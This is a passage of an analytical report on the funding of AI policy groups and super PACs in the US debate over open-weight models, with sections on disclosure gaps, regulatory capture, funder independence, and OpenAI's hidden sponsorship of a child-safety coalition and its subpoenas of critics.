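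Four people have provided almost all the money. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's project on corporate election spending, lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The other named gifts total less than $1 million, including $500,000 to Think Big from the investor Ron Conway and $100,000 from a company affiliated with the AI search firm Perplexity.

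Published totals for the network differ, partly because money moves between its committees. Citation Needed puts the three committees' combined receipts at $80.8 million, but NOTUS reported that $5 million of Think Big's $5.5 million had come from Leading the Future. Without that transfer, the total is about $75.8 million, which matches the sum of the named donors' gifts.

In April 2026 the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but Leading the Future's filing for the period to 31 March showed $75.5 million. Some of the difference may be unpaid pledges. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the Brockmans had backed out of a pledge of another $25 million, and Brockman told OpenAI's staff that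 he had no plans to give it, according to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026). Some of the money may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated 501(c)(4) that runs issue campaigns. Leading the Future gave it $5 million in 2025, and it doesn't have to name its other donors.

By 14 October 2026, Leading the Future had received $75.98 million and had $23.82 million left. It had passed $47 million to other committees (Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026)). Nearly all of the network's money came in before April, so by the general election it was mostly spending its reserves.

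The donors do not all have the same interest in open weights. Andreessen Horowitz invests in open-model companies, while OpenAI earns its money from closed models. Andreessen Horowitz also invests in OpenAI. OpenAI says Brockman donated in a personal capacity.

### Public First

Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, set up Public First to support candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. Its central organisation, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) that gives money to three super PACs, one called Public First, one for Democrats and one for Republicans.

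Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says that the group may not use either donation to influence the election of any candidate. The restriction covers only Anthropic's money, so if the group spends that money on policy advertising and staff, it can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

Most of those other donors are unknown. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported the group's total at the end of June, before Anthropic's second gift. Roughly $60 million of that had therefore come from donors other than Anthropic, and only a few million of it from people who can be identified. The second gift, in July, would have taken the total past $100 million.

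A super PAC that receives money from a 501(c)(4) reports the 501(c)(4) as the donor. In the spring of 2026 Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million had reached the super PACs in this way from people who had not been named. The sum has since grown to more than four times that. The latest figures, to 30 September, are in Transformer's own tracker:

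- *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), the Democratic affiliate, received $15.4 million from Public First Action.
- *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), the Republican affiliate, received $7.94 million.
- *Public First* (2026), the lead committee, received $1 million.

That makes $24.3 million, none of it from Anthropic if the company's condition was met. Excluding transfers among themselves, the three committees had received about $29.7 million, so about four-fifths of their money came from donors whom voters cannot identify.

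The named donors are mostly people who work at AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to the lead committee, and Anthropic employees account for about $3.2 million of the $3.9 million that individuals gave it. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta made smaller gifts to the network. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000, the most of any named donor outside the industry. He told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the industry's political spending, and that using a 501(c)(4) in this way seemed "pretty standard".

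Leading the Future is more transparent about its election money than Public First, because its donors give to the super PAC directly. Public First's affiliates are more open about Anthropic, which announced its own gifts, than about their other donors. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors with Transformer.

### Where the election money went

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primary elections in 2026. Of this, $21.3 million went into one Democratic primary for a New York City congressional seat. Think Big spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's AI safety law, and Jobs and Democracy spent about $13 million supporting him. Bores lost by 39% to 35%.

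Both networks spent less on the general election. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending by late October had gone to contested general election races. By 1 December the Public First affiliates had reported $26.4 million in independent spending over the election cycle, while Citation Needed counted $37.3 million for the Leading the Future network. CNBC, whose figures UA.News reposted in *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, counted $39 million for the safeguards side by 20 October. That total seems to include groups outside the Public First network.

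Meta, the largest American company that built its AI reputation on open weights, has its own political committees. An unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists $45 million in one and $20 million in another, and describes both as dormant. It shows only $1.9 million in spending, through two other committees active in Texas and Illinois state races.

*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), from the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants stricter limits on political money, puts the industry's political gifts before the midterms at more than $180 million. That figure includes gifts to 501(c)(4) groups as well as super PACs, so much of it will never appear as election spending. Little of the money is directly connected to open weights. The two networks mainly disagree over whether states may regulate AI and how strict the rules should be.

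### The main figures together

The income figures cover different years and sometimes longer periods, so they show only the rough size of each group.

| Group | Position on open weights | Main funders | Latest income | What is not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Binding safety rules for open and closed models | Good Ventures, until the exit grant | $13.0 million in recorded grants, 2023–2024 | Who gave through community and donor-advised funds |
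| Future of Life Institute | The same duties for open and closed models | Vitalik Buterin | About $665 million in 2021, a single gift | Recent gifts, until its returns appear |
| Horizon Institute | None | Good Ventures, donor-advised funds | $13.1 million a year | The people behind the donor-advised funds |
| Mozilla | Keep release legal | Google, for search placement | $653 million in 2023 | The terms of Google's contract |
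| Linux Foundation | Keep release legal | Member companies | About $290 million in 2024 | Each company's total payments |
| Open Source Initiative | Keep release legal, with a strict definition of "open source" | Company sponsors, Sloan Foundation | About $1 million a year or less | Exact sums from each sponsor |
| AI Alliance | Regulate uses, not models | IBM, Meta and other members | Not published | What the founders spend |
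| Open-Source AI Foundation | Civilian agencies should buy only open-source AI | Unknown | Not published; announced a $10 million campaign | All donors |
| EleutherAI | Keep release legal | Open Philanthropy, Omidyar Network, Hugging Face, Stability AI | Budget under $3 million in 2025 | How much each funder gave |
| Leading the Future | None stated; wants one federal framework | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | $76.0 million from August 2025 to October 2026 | Donors to Build American AI |
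| Public First Action | None stated; wants stronger safeguards | Anthropic, anonymous donors | More than $80 million by June 2026, then $20 million more | The source of most of the first $80 million |

### What the filings leave out

American charities, advocacy organisations and trade associations report their finances each year to the IRS on Form 990. A group whose year ends in December must file by the following mid-May, but can get an automatic extension to November. A gift made in January 2025 may not be reported until November 2026, and the IRS often takes months more to publish the return. Most of what these groups received during the 2026 campaigns will become public in the second half of 2027.

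The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays the salaries of early-career reporters at established news organisations, is an example of the delay. It says that the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each gave it between $100,000 and $1 million, and that Open Philanthropy is its largest donor. In late 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* could not find the Future of Life Institute's gift in the institute's latest tax return, because that return stopped at the end of 2023. Tarbell publishes Transformer, the source of several figures above, and says that donors have no say over its journalism.

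The returns can also be misleading about where money came from. A donor-advised fund is an account at a larger charity. The donor takes the tax deduction at once and later recommends grants, which the recipient sees as coming from the charity. In 2024 Horizon, which trains AI policy staff, received $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, both of which run such accounts (Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*). The purpose given for the $7.5 million is "HEALTH". The people who recommended the grants could be Moskovitz and Tuna or someone with no connection to them.

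Grant pages and tax records don't always match, even for a donor that publishes its grants. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists $9.2 million from Good Ventures, which is the total of Open Philanthropy's two general support grants from November 2022 and April 2023, though it dates the first to 2023. Open Philanthropy's other two grants, worth $3.3 million, are missing from that figure, perhaps because another organisation paid them. Adding the published grants to the tax records would count much of the money twice, while using only the tax records would miss about a quarter of Open Philanthropy's support.

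CSET has no tax return of its own because it is part of Georgetown University, and its finances are included in the university's. Computing power, staff time and free software that companies give to a project may be worth a lot but barely appear in a nonprofit's accounts. A company's spending on its own advocates is not a donation, so the industry side of a campaign looks smaller in these records than it is.

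Super PACs report to the Federal Election Commission much faster, but voters can still learn too late who funded them. Building the Future, a fourth committee in the Leading the Future network, began advertising in mid-October 2026 to support candidates who favour data centres. In November, Citation Needed's page showed that the committee had spent $2.5 million but reported no income, because the last detailed filing before the election ran only to 14 October.

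## Do the groups speak for the public or for their funders?

Tax filings show who paid a group, but not whether the group would have argued differently without the money. Each side in the dispute over open models accuses the other of speaking for its backers. Critics say that the safety groups' warnings of catastrophe help the companies that already lead in AI, and that the openness groups' appeals to freedom help the companies that profit when models are free.

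### Politico's investigation

The accusation against the safety groups rests largely on an October 2023 Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy, through the Horizon Institute, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law lets nonprofits do this.

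Three senators who were helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, prepare AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow came straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed with Senator Josh Hawley that companies should need a government licence to develop advanced AI.

Politico also found that Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND, had written a detailed licensing plan that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. In April 2023, the month RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, Alstott emailed the plan to several people at the Omidyar Network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet.

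Open Philanthropy also had ties to the companies. Holden Karnofsky, its former chief executive and by then its director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been the roommate of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Luke Muehlhauser, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's four-member board. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Dustin Moskovitz's software company, in 2016. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

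Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a licensing system would entrench the leading companies because few others could comply with it. She also feared lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought fellows should not draft laws on subjects where their backers might gain. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

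Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, choose fellows' offices or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. The last claim seems to conflict with an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document, which said the programme would consider applicants who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said the programme valued ideological diversity. RAND confirmed the email and said Alstott had wanted the plan kept private because it was unfinished. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, called the idea that money motivated the funder or its grantees "misguided".

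Politico showed that the network had access to lawmakers and company ties that lawmakers should have known about, but not that any fellow had changed a bill. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan, and Congress never adopted it. Fortune, summarising the investigation that month, called the influence covert. The word fits Alstott's email better than it fits Horizon, which listed its fellows and their backgrounds on its website.

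*Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Google, Microsoft and other companies were also helping to pay AI staffers in Congress through a nonprofit, the American Association for the Advancement of Science. In June 2026, another nonprofit, the ITI Institute, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, where they met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws, according to *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026). The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* recommends binding rules on such contact between officials and industry. Fair rules would have to cover foundations as well.

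### Would the rules have helped the leading companies?

Levine also answered the accusation on economic grounds. He argued that rules for the most advanced models would create costs for companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but would not affect start-ups and independent researchers because they build less dangerous systems.

Whether he was right depends on how lawmakers write the rule. California's SB 53 puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which is the kind of rule Levine described. Requiring every company to get a licence before training a powerful model would be closer to what Raji feared, since a newcomer would have to satisfy the regulator before earning anything. A limit on publishing weights would fall between the two, because only a large company could breach it, but start-ups that build on that company's models would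 lose access to them.

The two companies in Politico's story also disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, but in June 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Open Philanthropy had closer ties to Anthropic, so the researchers it funded who favoured licensing were promoting a policy that Clark had publicly opposed.

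The companies' replies to the NTIA in March 2024 are further evidence against the accusation, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not ask for limits on open models. OpenAI (2024) wrote that publishing weights and selling access were both "tools for achieving beneficial AI". It said it had released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages, publishing the full version after it saw no significant misuse. It had kept the more capable GPT-3 closed, partly so it could respond to misuse and partly because selling access paid for its research.

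OpenAI thought that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more should assess them for catastrophic risk before any release, open or closed. It would have excused cheaper models, because testing could take up a large part of a small developer's budget. Levine had described a similar arrangement. But OpenAI also wanted testers to consider how criminals could modify an open model, and pointed out that its developer might be unable to rely on safeguards. If everyone followed that advice, OpenAI could sell access to some models that Meta would have to keep private.

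Even so, OpenAI asked for much less than the Center for AI Policy or MIRI, which both wanted to keep the weights of dangerous models private. These two groups made demands that the closed developers declined to make, which would be odd if the groups were fronts for those developers.

A front group, however, could let companies push for positions they don't take publicly. Their private lobbying may also differ from their public letters, and by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. The 2024 replies therefore make the accusation less likely to be true for that period but don't settle it for later ones.

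### The accusation against the openness groups

Politico's investigation has no obvious counterpart on the openness side. Critics point instead to the companies associated with Mozilla and its allies. Employees of Meta and Mistral signed Mozilla's 2023 statement on openness, and Mozilla signed the July 2026 letter on open weights alongside Nvidia and Meta. A lawmaker who distrusts Meta may listen to Mozilla, the publisher of Firefox, and a law that keeps publication unrestricted helps Meta regardless of who asks for it.

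Groups can serve industry's interests without being insincere. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 people who work on AI policy. One, a leader at an American think tank, said that actors with more selfish goals can "accidentally or purposely" co-opt someone's genuine support for regulation. A former congressional staffer said that industry can support people who already share its beliefs instead of paying people to change their minds.

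The openness groups answer that they defended open technology before these companies had models to release, and that they want things the companies don't. Mark Surman told senators in 2023 that open-source developers should face binding rules and that some companies use talk of openness as a facade. The Open Source Initiative refuses to call Llama open source.

Such criticism does a company little harm unless lawmakers adopt the groups' distinctions. The EU's exemption for open models requires a free and open-source licence, so it probably leaves out Llama. An exemption written by a company would probably have included it. In the United States, the groups have mostly asked the government to leave all open weights alone, and Mozilla's position and Meta's have had nearly the same practical effect.

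### Regulatory capture

People on both sides call these arrangements "regulatory capture", often without defining it. Wei and colleagues define it as policy that goes against the public interest because industry influenced policymakers. Companies have not captured a government if they persuade it to adopt a good policy, or if they lobby for a bad one and fail. By this definition, what Politico described was not capture, since no licensing law followed.

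The definition of capture also requires agreement on what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, including innovation, competitiveness, community empowerment and preventing harm. People who disagree about open weights usually disagree about how to rank such goals. Each side can therefore call the other's victory capture, which adds nothing to their existing disagreement.

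Most people who use the term "regulatory capture" in AI debates have in mind a theory that the economist George Stigler published in 1971, in which established companies seek strict rules because newcomers can't afford to follow them. Most of the interviewees expected the opposite problem, that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors. An economist among them said that rules could hardly be the barrier to entry when a training run costs a billion dollars. Someone at a think tank said that developers weren't yet seeking protection because they had not turned their models into successful products, which is no longer true.

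*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues from history that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out rivals, and that large ones have more often taken advantage of existing rules. It also predicts that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many other interests, including universities, lawyers, the media and health care companies, whose work AI threatens.

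The interviews give some reason to doubt that safety rules are a plot by the leading developers, and some reason to be suspicious of arguments for openness. When asked how companies influence policy, 15 of the 17 interviewees mentioned setting the agenda, more than mentioned any other method. Their examples included warnings that regulation would mean losing an arms race with China and the claim that open source drives growth. Interviewees also mentioned companies that had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its open-source exemption.

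These were the impressions of 17 people in early 2024, and Wei and colleagues chose to study only companies. They therefore didn't cover a foundation that pays for congressional fellows, though it might influence policy by some of the same methods. They also warned that it was too early to say that anyone had captured American AI policy, and that some companies accuse others of capture to serve themselves. They cited public statements by Andreessen Horowitz and the head of Hugging Face as examples of accusations that may not be sincere.

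### Bootleggers and Baptists

A later theory better describes what happens when a campaigner and a company want the same law. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, which Yandle wrote in 1983 while executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, discusses American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they closed the competition for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to support the laws, and the bootleggers provided resources that politicians need. Regulators were content because the laws were easy to enforce.

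The Baptists-and-bootleggers theory fits both campaigns over open models. If a government restricted open weights to prevent biological attacks, MIRI would be the Baptist, and a company that sells closed models would be the bootlegger. If a government protected open weights in the name of free inquiry, the Center for Democracy & Technology would be the Baptist, and the bootleggers would include Nvidia, which sells the chips used to run open models. As the R Street Institute notes, such alliances need not be cynical. The Baptists did not arrange for the bootleggers to profit, and those profits did not affect whether drinking was harmful.

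A rule that benefits a company is weak evidence that the company controls the regulator. Tran and colleagues, citing the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, note that a match between a regulation and one group's preferences does not establish capture, because the regulator might have reached the same decision for its own reasons. Likewise, a nonprofit whose position suits its donor may have reached that position independently.

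Baptists and bootleggers disagree on details. A sincere Baptist, unlike a bootlegger, would also want the police to pursue illegal Sunday sales. When a nonprofit and a company share a cause, it is therefore useful to look for a provision that one wants and the other would oppose.

### Groups that opposed a funder's interest

The safety groups have asked for several provisions of this kind. The Center for AI Safety took money from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor had invested in Anthropic. Its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, then sponsored SB 1047, which Anthropic later compared unfavourably with the milder SB 53. In September 2026 the Action Fund, Encode and the Future of Life Institute asked Congress to require independent checks on models that companies use only internally. These checks would fall mainly on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

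Open Philanthropy began funding RAND's AI work about nine months before RAND published its finding that chatbots gave no significant help in planning biological attacks. The result undercut one of the funder's main worries. EleutherAI also took money from Open Philanthropy and opposed limits on open weights.

But a foundation can have interests that aren't financial. Open Philanthropy wants governments to take catastrophic risk seriously, and none of the safety groups it funds has campaigned against that, which is unsurprising because foundations choose groups that share their aims. The examples are therefore stronger evidence against a secret commercial motive than for the groups' freedom to disagree with their funder.

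Among the openness groups, the Open Source Initiative has the best record of independence from its funders. Google and Microsoft sponsor it, yet its definition of open-source AI excludes both companies' main models. Mozilla gets most of its income from Google and campaigns for models that compete with Google's closed ones. This shows less independence than it seems to, because Google also publishes some open models and signed the July 2026 letter. The Linux Foundation and the AI Alliance exist to carry out their members' shared projects, so they can't be expected to campaign against those members.

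The clearest example comes from outside the dispute over open models. In December 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, which holds about a quarter of OpenAI, gave $40.5 million to more than 200 nonprofits. One recipient, the faith and community network PICO California, belonged to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations critical of the company's restructuring. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that PICO received $450,000, with no restrictions on advocacy beyond the usual ones for charities, and said it would stay in the coalition.

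One grant did little to test PICO's independence, because the group had other supporters and had already taken its position. Staying independent will be harder if many nonprofits begin to count on the money every year. The OpenAI Foundation's assets were worth about $130 billion on paper, and it shared all but one of its board members with the company. Critics have called its grants for research on AI's harms "grantwashing".

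### Groups whose views came before the money

EleutherAI easily passes this test because its founders were building open models before anyone funded them. MIRI was founded in 2000, well before Open Philanthropy existed. Mozilla's programmers were publishing their browser's code years before Google began paying for search placement in it.

Some groups would not exist without their funders. Open Philanthropy started Horizon's fellowship and paid for CSET's launch, and IBM and Meta set up the AI Alliance. The people who joined these groups may already have held their opinions for years.

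A group's long-held view is good evidence that it is sincere. But donors can still unbalance the public debate without changing anyone's mind, by paying some people to work on a subject full-time while others do it in their spare time. When the Center for AI Policy closed for lack of money, Washington lost one of the few groups that had asked directly for limits on high-risk model weights. Mozilla, which favors openness, kept its views when it closed its advocacy division, but had fewer people to promote them.

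Dean Ball's count of the comments to the NTIA, published on Hyperdimensional, has the same weakness, because most of the people who had time to write long submissions had employers who paid them to do it.

### Groups that disclosed the tie

Even when a group is sincere, disclosing its funding lets readers decide how much to discount its argument. Open Philanthropy did fairly well on this. It published its grants and acknowledged to Politico that it had started Horizon's fellowship. But Levine would not say how much it had spent on the fellows beyond the first $3 million, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

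The study by Wei and colleagues doesn't fully disclose its own funding. They wrote it at RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. They thank "RAND supporters" for gifts that paid for the work but don't name them. These donors may have had no influence on the study, but readers who knew their names could ask whether they affected the choice to cover only corporate lobbying.

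In late 2025 NBC News published an article on OpenAI's legal demands to its nonprofit critics, including the Future of Life Institute. The institute helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which had paid the reporter. Tani reports that NBC added a note about this connection only after OpenAI complained. Tarbell said that it never directs its fellows' coverage, and OpenAI did not dispute the reporting. NBC could have included the note from the start without weakening the article.

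### A coalition that hid its sponsor

The clearest case of hidden sponsorship in AI policy concerns children's safety. According to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, co-sponsored a California bill on children and chatbots, which OpenAI's lobbyists opposed in 2025 and Governor Newsom vetoed. Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure, OpenAI proposed a rival one, and on 9 January 2026 they announced a joint version, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it wrote the joint version's text.

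OpenAI had publicly supported the measure, but it did not make clear its role in the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which asked other child-safety groups to endorse the same ideas. The San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI's lawyers had founded the coalition and that the company was its only funder. Futurism's *Open Secrets*, which relays the Standard's reporting, says that organisers at several nonprofits had thought the coalition was a grassroots group and that at least two groups withdrew. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* quotes one nonprofit leader, who told the Standard that the discovery left "a very grimy feeling". Gizmodo also reports that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to the campaign, and that the company's name was missing from the coalition's website and its messages to other groups.

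The confusion spread to local television news. A report reposted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* describes OpenAI as joining forces with the coalition, as if the coalition had existed without it.

This is astroturfing because lawmakers and voters would have counted each group that signed up as an independent supporter of the policy, when some of the groups did not know who was behind it. In March, EPIC (2026) and several child-safety organisations asked OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. In August, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1119, a bill on children and chatbots that was going through the legislature.

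No reporter has shown that a company secretly created any of the main groups in the dispute over open weights. The closest case is the Open-Source AI Foundation, which did not say who was paying for its advertising campaign. It may have an innocent reason, but nobody outside the group can check. The table applies the three tests to groups on both sides and to the two nonprofits connected with OpenAI.

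| Group | Has it opposed a funder's interest? | Did its view come before the money? | Did it disclose the tie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Its Action Fund backed a bill stricter than Anthropic wanted | Unclear | Yes, in its funder's published grants |
| Horizon Institute | Takes no policy positions | No, its funder began the programme | Partly |
| EleutherAI | Yes, it opposed limits on open weights | Yes | Funders known, amounts not |
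| Mozilla | Weakly, by promoting rivals to Google's closed models | Yes | Yes |
| Open Source Initiative | Yes, its definition excludes sponsors' main models | Yes, for software | Sponsors known, exact sums not |
| AI Alliance | No, it represents its members | No, IBM and Meta founded it | Members known, spending not |
| Open-Source AI Foundation | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell | No |
| PICO California | Yes, it stayed in a coalition critical of OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
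| Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition | No sign of it | No, OpenAI's lawyers founded it | Not to groups it approached |

### The OpenAI subpoenas

OpenAI had itself demanded to know who was paying its critics. On 19 August 2025, a man came to Tyler Johnston's home to serve legal documents, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*. Johnston is the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. It had published a 50-page report on OpenAI and organised an open letter about the company's restructuring.

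OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). It issued the subpoenas in its lawsuit with Elon Musk, a co-founder who had sued to stop its restructuring, and was looking for links between Musk and OpenAI's critics. The Verge lists the San Francisco Foundation, Encode, the campaign group Ekō and the Future of Life Institute among the recipients. The Midas Project's subpoena demanded all its communications with journalists, lawmakers and others.

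Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, publicly defended the subpoenas. He said that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case, that OpenAI wanted to find out about funding and possible conflicts of interest, and that it was normal for a sheriff's deputy to deliver a subpoena. According to The Decoder, he also claimed that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to make it consistent with other standards.

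The question about Musk was reasonable for at least one group, the Future of Life Institute, because he had been an early donor, but that gift was already public. The question made less sense for the Midas Project, since Johnston had criticised Musk's own AI company more harshly than OpenAI. A demand for every message to a lawmaker also goes well beyond what a company needs to find out whether a rival is funding the group.

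Even a subpoena that leads nowhere is a burden for a small group. Johnston said insurers turned down the Midas Project because of news coverage of the dispute. Nathan Calvin of Encode, in a statement collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, called the period the most stressful of his professional life. Robert Ross, a former foundation head who had advised OpenAI on its charitable work, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that the subpoenas were "distressing".

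The recipients kept criticising OpenAI, and Encode and the Future of Life Institute both signed the September 2026 letter to the Senate. This shows that OpenAI does not control them, but it is not evidence about their relations with their own donors. The episode also showed that when nonprofits disclose their supporters, the public can judge the groups more easily, but a hostile company can also put pressure on those supporters more easily. A rule requiring nonprofits to name large donors in their annual returns would let the public see possible conflicts of interest without giving companies access to private messages.

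### Whom the groups can claim to represent

A group that is independent of its funders may still not speak for the public. Few of the groups campaigning over open models have members who vote on their positions. MIRI, the Center for AI Safety, EleutherAI and the Center for Democracy & Technology are staffed organisations that speak for their own experts. BSA and the Linux Foundation have members, but mostly companies. PauseAI depends on volunteers and Encode began as a youth movement, so both can claim to speak for the people who gave their time, but not for a large part of the population.

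Some of the groups that signed the September 2026 letter, such as Consumer Reports and Common Cause, have far more members. But people join Consumer Reports for its product tests, so their membership is weak evidence of what they think about AI regulation. The letter also didn't mention open weights, so nobody can count those members as supporters or opponents of them.

Petitions better show how many people care about a cause, but nobody has collected signatures on open weights on a large scale. More than 1,800 people, many of them in the industry, signed Mozilla's 2023 statement. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The Midas Project's open letter got more than 10,000 signatures, but it asked OpenAI to be transparent about its restructuring.

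Anyone can comment in an official consultation, but agencies give little weight to comments from ordinary people. Tran and colleagues removed nearly identical comments from their collection because earlier research had found that mass campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules. They also cite a survey in which former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. A campaign group is therefore better off hiring one expert than persuading ten thousand people to write in, which favors groups with rich donors, whichever side they are on.

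Polls could show what the public thinks, but few have covered open weights. Most people have never had a reason to think about model weights, so their answers would depend heavily on how the pollster explained the question. Someone who would restrict models that might help a terrorist could also object to letting three or four companies control AI. If a poll mentioned only one of these concerns, its results would mostly reflect the pollster's choice.

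Seger and colleagues suggested in 2023 that citizens' assemblies could give the public a say in how companies develop AI. Members are usually chosen by lottery and hear from experts on all sides for several days before they vote. An assembly on open weights would be small and would cost more than a poll, and its funder would face the same questions about influence as the groups do. But its members would have heard about both biological weapons and concentrated power before giving their opinions.
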